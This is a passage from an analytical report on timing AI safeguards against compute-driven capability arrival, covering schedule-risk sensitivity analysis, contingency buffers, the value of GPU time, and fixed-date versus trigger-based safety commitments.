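| What is delayed | Safeguard comes first | Average time with the capability but no safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 64% | 2.6 months |
| Capability by 6 months | 82% | 1.0 month |
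| Capability by 6 months, safeguard by 3 | 74% | 1.7 months |
| Both by 6 months | 64% | 2.6 months |
| Safeguard by 6 months | 43% | 5.4 months |

Delaying the milestone and the safeguard equally gains no extra time between them, even if the shared delay is random. The benefit of late compute therefore depends on whether the safeguard needs compute too. Late chips won't delay a law, but they may delay a method for monitoring AI systems if researchers need large models to develop it, especially if a company short of compute cuts safety research first.

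A six-month hardware delay may also delay the capability by less than six months. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, the capability slips by only 2.5 months, and the safeguard comes first in 73% of runs instead of 82%. If the safeguard also slips by the full six months, it comes first in only 52% of runs, so the delay makes the safeguard less likely to come first.

### What extra time is worth

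The example treats a safeguard as either ready or not. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models protection as knowledge that builds up gradually and reduces the danger from every later model. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both a ceiling on the monthly risk of catastrophe and a deadline that prevents any capability from arriving more than 12 months late. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from overtaking the company.

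Gan's scenario covers the period from the Automated Coder to an AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Both numbers are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and other forecasters give much lower risks. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times too dangerous for the ceiling. Even with all compute devoted to safety, getting below the ceiling takes 17.2 months if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes. The deadline allows 30 months in total, so no policy can keep both promises if the true productivity is less than

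*17.2 / 30 = 57%*

of the assumed value.

One policy that can work is to spend a year on safety research alone and then follow the original development path. Compute quadruples during that year, so development needs only 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and safety research can use the rest. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed value. At 69%, the risk of catastrophe is 8%. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years, including all services during the year of safety research. Gan doesn't establish whether any policy would work if productivity is between 57% and 69% of the assumed value.

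Extra time can even increase the risk of catastrophe. In the model, each advance adds risk, and so does each month that a dangerous AI is in use. If safety research achieves nothing, restricting capability research so that the period lasts 30 months raises the risk by 5.4 percentage points, because dangerous AIs are in use for longer. A 12-month pause at the start instead lowers the risk by 4.7 points, because compute keeps growing during the pause and the company later moves through the most dangerous levels faster. This result assumes that moving faster doesn't make each advance more dangerous. If it does, a big jump after the pause could raise the risk.

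If safety research works and development resumes at its original pace after a pause, a one-month pause helps most at the start, when nearly all the danger lies ahead. In the scenario, with the usual share of compute going to safety, a pause that starts after about month 16 does more harm than good.

Gan doesn't model late hardware, since compute doubles every six months in every run. The equations would also make a hardware delay look safer than it may be, because capability research depends on the amount of compute it gets, while safety research depends only on its share of the total. In the model, a company that lost half its chips would develop new capabilities about 30% more slowly but learn just as much about safety per month. That is similar to the row of the table in which only the capability is late. If safety research needs large experiments, the model should make it depend on the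 amount of compute too, and late hardware would then help less.

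## Which assumptions matter most, and how to plan for early and late arrival

A release-date forecast can depend on dozens of uncertain inputs, more than anyone has time to research. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each one changes the result, which helps a modeller decide what to research next. It is less useful for deciding what a builder should fix.

The site with three late inputs can serve as an example again, this time followed through to release. Its building, power and chips are each three months late on average. Suppose that fit-out adds an average delay of two months, and that training and testing (together, the release stage) add another four. All five delays are independent and exponential, so the total delay is

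*Y = latest of (building, power, chips) + fit-out + release*

The mean is 5.5 + 2 + 4 = 11.5 months. The variance is 12.25 + 4 + 16 = 32.25, which gives a standard deviation of 5.7 months. The P10 is 5.2 months, the P50 is 10.5 months and the P80 is 15.7 months.

### Changing one input at a time

The simplest method is to set every input to a typical value, then move one at a time from low to high. A tornado chart shows the resulting ranges as horizontal bars, with the longest at the top. If every delay in the example equals its median, the model comes out 6.2 months late. The table shows the effect of moving each delay from its P10 to its P90.

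| Delay that changes | Total at its P10 | Total at its P90 | Length of bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 3.9 months | 12.7 months | 8.8 months |
| Building, power or chips (each) | 6.2 | 11.1 | 4.8 |
| Fit-out | 5.1 | 9.5 | 4.4 |

The table's starting point of 6.2 months is misleading because the true median is 10.5 months. Changing one input at a time also hides the value of early chips, because the site still has to wait for the building and the power. If all three inputs came in at their P10, release would be 1.8 months earlier.

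Schedule software usually draws tornado charts using the correlation between each risk and the finish date in the simulation. In the house-building example in GAO's *Schedule Assessment Guide*, an incomplete design has the highest correlation with the project's duration, at 30%, followed by unavailable materials at 26%. GAO warns that these correlations have limited use for deciding which risk to tackle first. For example, a high correlation for the task "set steel columns" doesn't show whether the cause is the weather, the crew or the steel supplier.

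### Screening a long list

In 1991, the statistician Max Morris published a method for identifying a model's unimportant inputs using relatively few runs, so that they can be discarded. The program picks a random starting point, changes one input by a small step and records the effect. It then changes the next input from there, and so on until it has changed them all. Each round takes one more run than there are inputs, so 20 rounds with 200 inputs take 4,020 runs.

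For each input, the modeller looks at the effect's average size and how much the effect varies between rounds. At the example site, an extra day of release delay always postpones the model by a day. An extra day of chip delay matters only if the chips arrive last, which happens in a third of runs, so its effect averages a third of a day and varies widely. Wide variation often means that an input's effect depends on other inputs. The modeller can drop inputs whose average effect is close to zero and study the rest properly.

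### Dividing up the variance

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, measure what share of the variance each input accounts for. They come in two kinds:

*first-order: Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)*

*total: Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)*

The first-order index of input *i* is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of *i*. The total index is the share that would remain, on average, if they learned every other input instead, so it includes *i*'s interactions with them.

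A program can estimate both indices from pairs of runs. For the first-order index, the two runs share the value of input *i* but redraw every other input, and the covariance between their results estimates the numerator. For the total index, the two runs differ only in input *i*, and the modeller takes half the average squared difference between their results.

| Delay | First-order | Total | Average time saved by removing it |
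|---|---|---|---|
| Building, power or chips (each) | 11% | 14% | 1 month |
| All three inputs as a group | 38% | 38% | 5.5 months |
| Fit-out | 12% | 12% | 2 months |
| Release | 50% | 50% | 4 months |

The first-order indices of the five separate delays add up to 96%. The remaining 4% comes from interactions between the building, power and chip delays. The total indices add up to 104% because summing them counts each interaction more than once, as *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (2018) explains.

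Knowing the release delay exactly in advance would reduce the standard deviation from 5.7 months to 4.0, more than knowing any other one of these delays.

### Inputs that are late together

These percentages are easy to interpret only if the inputs are independent. Suppose one shortage makes the building, power and chips late by exactly the same amount. The total variance is then 29, with 9 from the shared delay and 4 and 16 from the other two inputs. Learning any one of the three delays reveals the other two, so each has a first-order index of 31%, and the five first-order indices add up to 162%. Each of the three has a total index of zero, because anyone who knows the other two already knows it. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that when inputs are dependent, first-order effects can add up to more than the whole variance and total effects can add up to less.

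Shapley effects, which come from game theory, avoid this. The modeller adds the inputs to the known set one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the extra variance each one explains. The shares are never negative and always add up to 100%, even when inputs are dependent (*Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, 2022). In the shared-shortage example, the building, power and chips get 10% each.

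With independent delays they would get 13% each. The figures are similar, but the situations differ in a way that matters to a builder, who would face three separate problems instead of a single shortage. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) lists as a limitation that Shapley effects can't distinguish interaction from dependence.

Making the common cause a separate input is usually clearer. If the example site is due in five years and faces a 4% yearly chance of a 20-month stoppage in chip production, the stoppage accounts for 65% of the variance, and release's share drops from 50% to 17%. But variance gives a lot of weight to extreme outcomes. The stoppage moves the P10 by less than two weeks, so a safety team worried about early arrival can almost ignore it.

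### Uncertain numbers and uncertain models

Suppose the modeller doesn't know the average release delay and thinks that two and six months are equally likely. The variance of that delay is then 24 instead of 16. Of this, 20 comes from random variation between projects and 4 from not knowing the average. More records would reduce only the 4.

Uncertainty about the model's structure concerns which events belong in the model and how they are connected. GAO's house example shows how much these choices can change a forecast. The original schedule had the house finished on 10 February. When the analysts gave each task a shortest, most likely and longest duration, the finish date with a 70% chance of being met was 2 March. When they simulated specific risks, such as an incomplete design or unavailable inspectors, and let one risk delay several tasks, that date was 14 April.

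Structural assumptions make a larger difference in compute forecasts. Halving compute growth delays a milestone four years away by 48 months if software progress depends on compute, and by 13 months if software keeps improving regardless. The 35-month difference is six times the standard deviation of all the delays at the example site. A Sobol analysis within either model would attribute none of the variance to this assumption, because each model fixes it. The original *AI 2027* simulation similarly left out uncertainty about how quickly doublings speed up.

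A modeller can include a structural question by choosing between the models at random in each run. This requires a probability for each model, which is often only an opinion, and the combined P50 may be a date that is unlikely under either model. Reporting each model's results separately is usually more useful.

### What is worth fixing

The release delay accounts for half the variance at the example site, but removing it would save four months on average, compared with 5.5 months for removing all three input delays. Variance measures how unpredictable a delay is, rather than how long it is. A permit that always takes 12 months adds nothing to the variance, yet halving that time could save six months.

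Fixing each additional input saves the builder more time than fixing the one before. Removing one delay cuts the average wait from 5.5 months to 4.5, removing a second cuts it to 3, and removing the third cuts it to zero.

This makes it risky to choose fixes one by one. If all five cost the same, the best three to buy are release, fit-out and one input, which together save seven months. The best four are release and all three inputs, which save 9.5 months. A builder who bought the best three first and then added a second input would save only 8.5 months. A simulation can compare packages of fixes, and common random numbers reduce the number of runs needed.

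GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a similar approach to a veterans' hospital project in Las Vegas. GAO's analysts simulated 20 risks across a schedule of 6,098 activities and ranked them by how many calendar days the project would save without each one. Ranking the causes of an AI model's release delay this way takes some judgement, because part of the delay may be safety testing that has found a real problem.

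### How much time to hold in reserve

Contingency is whatever a planner holds in reserve against delay, and its simplest form is a later promised date. How much later depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. If a month of lateness costs *L* and a month of unused buffer costs *E*, the cheapest date to promise is the one that the project will meet with probability

*p = L / (L + E)*

If early and late arrival are equally costly, the best date to plan for is the P50. If late arrival costs four times as much as early arrival, the best date is the P80, which at the example site means planning for a delay of 15.7 months instead of 10.5.

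A buffer shared across the whole project can be smaller than separate buffers for each stage. Adding up the P50s of the inputs, fit-out and release gives 8.9 months, which the project has only a 37% chance of meeting. Adding up their P80s gives 17.6 months and an 86% chance. Sharing one buffer gives an 80% chance with two months less, because a quick fit-out can make up for a late building. GAO also advises planners not to count float as contingency. Float is the time a task can slip without delaying the project, and any task on the same path can use it up.

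NASA has the best-known policy of this kind. In 2009 it adopted the joint confidence level, the probability that a project will stay within both its budget and its schedule. NASA tells its directorates to plan and budget at 70% unless a senior official approves another level. Project managers receive only enough money for the 50% level, and headquarters keeps the difference. *Assessing the Impact of Confidence Levels in Funding and Budgeting* (Bitten and Hunt, 2017) explains that a manager with spare money tends to find a use for it, such as an extra test, so the money never gets back to the projects that need it.

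Bitten and Hunt simulated a mixed portfolio of 25 missions. Budgeting at the 70% confidence level instead of the historical 20% cut average cost growth from 47% to 11%. Reserves tie up money that could pay for other missions, so they looked for the highest confidence level that didn't noticeably reduce the number of launches. Their results supported NASA's 70% and 50% levels for the mixed portfolio, but the best levels for a set of identical missions were 55% and 40%. A company with one huge campus and a company with 20 medium-sized ones should therefore not copy each other's buffers.

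### Did the buffers work?

The evidence from real missions is mixed. Prince (2019), in *The Efficacy of NASA's JCL Policy*, compared 13 missions that had a joint confidence analysis with 25 that did not. After the preliminary design review, schedules grew by an average of 29.1% with the analysis and 27.7% without it. With so few missions, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 20 percentage points less growth with the analysis to 23 points more, so the analysis may have helped a lot or not at all.

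Prince's data also include each project's own estimate, which leaves out the reserve held at headquarters. Figures from NASA's science directorate use the agency's formal commitment, which includes that reserve. For 13 science missions, 11 of them from the group with a joint confidence analysis, costs exceeded the projects' estimates by 20.4% on average but the commitments by only 4.5%. The estimates apparently got no better, but the reserves covered most of the overrun, which still helps whoever has to meet the commitment.

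Reserves do less for the very largest projects. Of 53 major NASA projects since 2009, 30 had cost overruns below 15%, but three projects from the Artemis Moon programme accounted for almost half of the total overrun (GAO's *NASA*, 2025). Reserves may also do less for the first multi-gigawatt campuses, because few finished projects resemble them.

A forecast can also be too pessimistic. For the hospital in Las Vegas, GAO's simulation gave a P50 of 1 March 2012 and a P80 of 17 May 2012, and it indicated that the official deadline of 29 August 2011 could not be met. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, more than three months after the deadline but at only the 5th to 10th percentile of the forecast. The simulation assumed that nobody would take further steps to reduce the risks, but the project team may have taken some. The risks may also have been smaller than the experts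 thought.

### What a month of compute is worth

Builders can buy time as well as reserve it, and for that they need a price. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026), in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers*, value every hour that a GPU spends waiting for electricity at $2.40, the rental price of an H100. They reason that a company which can't get that much value from a chip should rent it out. For a site with 100,000 GPUs, one month of delay costs

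*100,000 × 730 hours × $2.40 = $175 million*

At this price, some common precautions at the example site would be worth the following, before subtracting what they cost.

| Precaution | Average time saved | Value for 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Order one input three months earlier | 0.6 months | $110 million |
| Add an independent second supplier for one input | 0.75 | $130 million |
| Guarantee one input on time | 1.0 | $175 million |
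| Order all three inputs three months earlier | 2.7 | $480 million |

A second supplier protects much less against delays if both suppliers buy their steel from the same mill. Ordering early ties up money, and chips lose value while they sit in a warehouse. Leased capacity can replace a late site, but on-demand GPUs sold out in the spring of 2026, so a developer has to reserve them before it knows whether it will need them.

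Newkirk and colleagues used their price of time to compare ways of powering a site. They assume that a solar and battery plant takes two years to build, a gas plant about four including the wait for turbines, and a grid connection two and a half to five, depending on the state. If they count only the cost of energy, the grid is usually cheapest. Once they add the value of lost compute, solar with batteries and direct-current wiring costs least in 85% of locations in the continental United States. The share falls to 55% if gas takes three years. At the median location, the value of a GPU-hour would have to drop to $1.61 for the grid to cost the same as this solar design.

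These results depend on uncertain construction times. The study varies them by up to 50% but doesn't draw random delays, so it has no merge effect. It assumes that buying thousands of acres takes no extra time, and that suppliers can deliver direct-current equipment, some of which isn't yet commercially available. Its grid delays come from queues of power stations waiting to connect, and queues of data centres may move at a different speed. Four years for gas also looks slow compared with the Carnegie Endowment's average of 13 months for American sites powered mainly by their own generators. Newkirk and colleagues accept that rented turbines and spare capacity can help for now, but expect developers to use them up.

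The $2.40 is also probably too high for a developer that hasn't bought its chips yet. Rent has to cover the purchase price, so a developer that can wait to buy them until the power is ready avoids part of the loss. The full amount fits better if the chips are already in storage. For a company racing to train the leading model, the authors think it may be too low. The figure measures value to the company, and the public may have little to gain from getting a model earlier if nobody has finished testing it.

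### Planning for early arrival

Safety teams and governments face a different trade-off. If a safeguard is ready too early, staff and computers sit idle, but if the capability arrives first, people are exposed to it without protection. Suppose a month of exposure is nine times as bad as a month of idle preparation. By the same reasoning as for buffers, the safeguard should be ready by a date that leaves only a 10% chance of the capability arriving earlier. At the example site, that date is 5.2 months after the project's scheduled completion, even though the builder might sensibly promise customers delivery 15.7 months late.

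The P80 still matters for the budget, because a testing team funded only to the P50 would run out of money before release in half of all runs.

A P10 date from a builder's model may also be too late. In the example, no input arrives early and the developer has no other site. Real developers have put GPUs in fabric structures and moved compute from customers to training, and better software can reduce the size of the cluster they need. A safety team should add these shortcuts to the model even if the builder has no reason to plan around them.

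Testers need spare capacity too, because models queue for them as sites queue for a commissioning crew. If each test takes a month on average, cutting the testers' utilisation from 80% to 50% shortens the average wait from four months to one. A shared shortage makes peaks in demand for testing worse, because the sites it held up may all open soon after it ends. A government that wants quick tests therefore has to pay for testers who are often idle.

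### A fixed date or a trigger

A team can act when a specified event occurs instead of on a chosen date. AI companies already do this in their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes "if-then commitments", such as a promise to strengthen security if a model proves able to help novices make weapons. Most of these commitments depend on tests of a trained model, which come too late for a safeguard that takes months to prepare. Energised capacity gives an earlier warning because a developer needs it before starting a large training run.

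Suppose training and testing at the example site should take six months from the energised date, followed by the usual release delay, which averages four months. A safeguard takes six months to prepare. A team with a fixed-date plan decides today when the safeguard will be ready, while a team with a trigger-based plan starts preparing it on the energised date.

| Plan | Release comes before the safeguard | Average months of exposure | Average months the safeguard waits |
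|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date at the P50 | 50% | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Fixed date at the P10 | 10% | 0.1 | 6.4 |
| Trigger, always noticed at once | 0% | 0 | 4.0 |
| Trigger, noticed three months late in one run out of five | 11% | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| Whichever is earlier: the P10 date or the unreliable trigger | 2% | under 0.1 | 6.7 |

A reliable trigger is safer than both fixed dates and wastes less time than the P10 date, because it adjusts to every delay before the site gets power. It works only if the event leaves enough time to prepare the safeguard. A safeguard that took nine months to prepare would come too late in 53% of runs even if the team noticed the trigger immediately, so that team would need an earlier event, such as chip delivery. A safeguard against misuse inside the company would also have to be ready by the end of training, when the capability already exists.

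### Missed triggers and moved thresholds

If the team notices the event three months late in one run out of five, the safety advantage disappears. This could easily happen, because a developer may train the model at an older site by taking compute away from customers, so that no new capacity opens. Outsiders who rely on satellite images can also see only a site's cooling equipment, not the chips inside.

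Companies can also design projects to stay below a threshold, as Project Jupiter's developers tried to do with the pollution limit. A trigger set at one gigawatt per site might lead a company to build two 900-megawatt sites. Counting each company's total capacity, including what it leases, would make this harder.

Thresholds based on a model's abilities are harder still for outsiders to check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often rely on internal tests and that their thresholds differ widely. OpenAI's framework has two levels for cyberattacks and Google DeepMind's has one. Anthropic's has had none since February 2026, when a new version dropped the category. The same model could therefore require new safeguards at one company and none at another. Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outside auditors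 could check, but they found too little evidence to set one for biological weapons.

A company can also change a trigger after others have planned around it. *Silent Revision* (2026) sets out rules for tracking undisclosed changes to these frameworks, with a separate category for changes to when a company must test and which results count as crossing a threshold. Some triggers loosen the rules. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) notes Anthropic's position that a developer may lower its safeguards if a competitor passes a threshold without such safeguards. Commercial pressure could undermine even a perfectly specified commitment, according to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025).

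A calendar date avoids most of these problems, because nobody can hide it from the team. The last row of the table therefore combines a calendar date with the trigger. The team aims for the P10 date but starts sooner if the site gets power sooner. Release then comes before the safeguard in only 2% of runs, even with the unreliable trigger, but the safeguard waits 6.7 months on average instead of 3.6.
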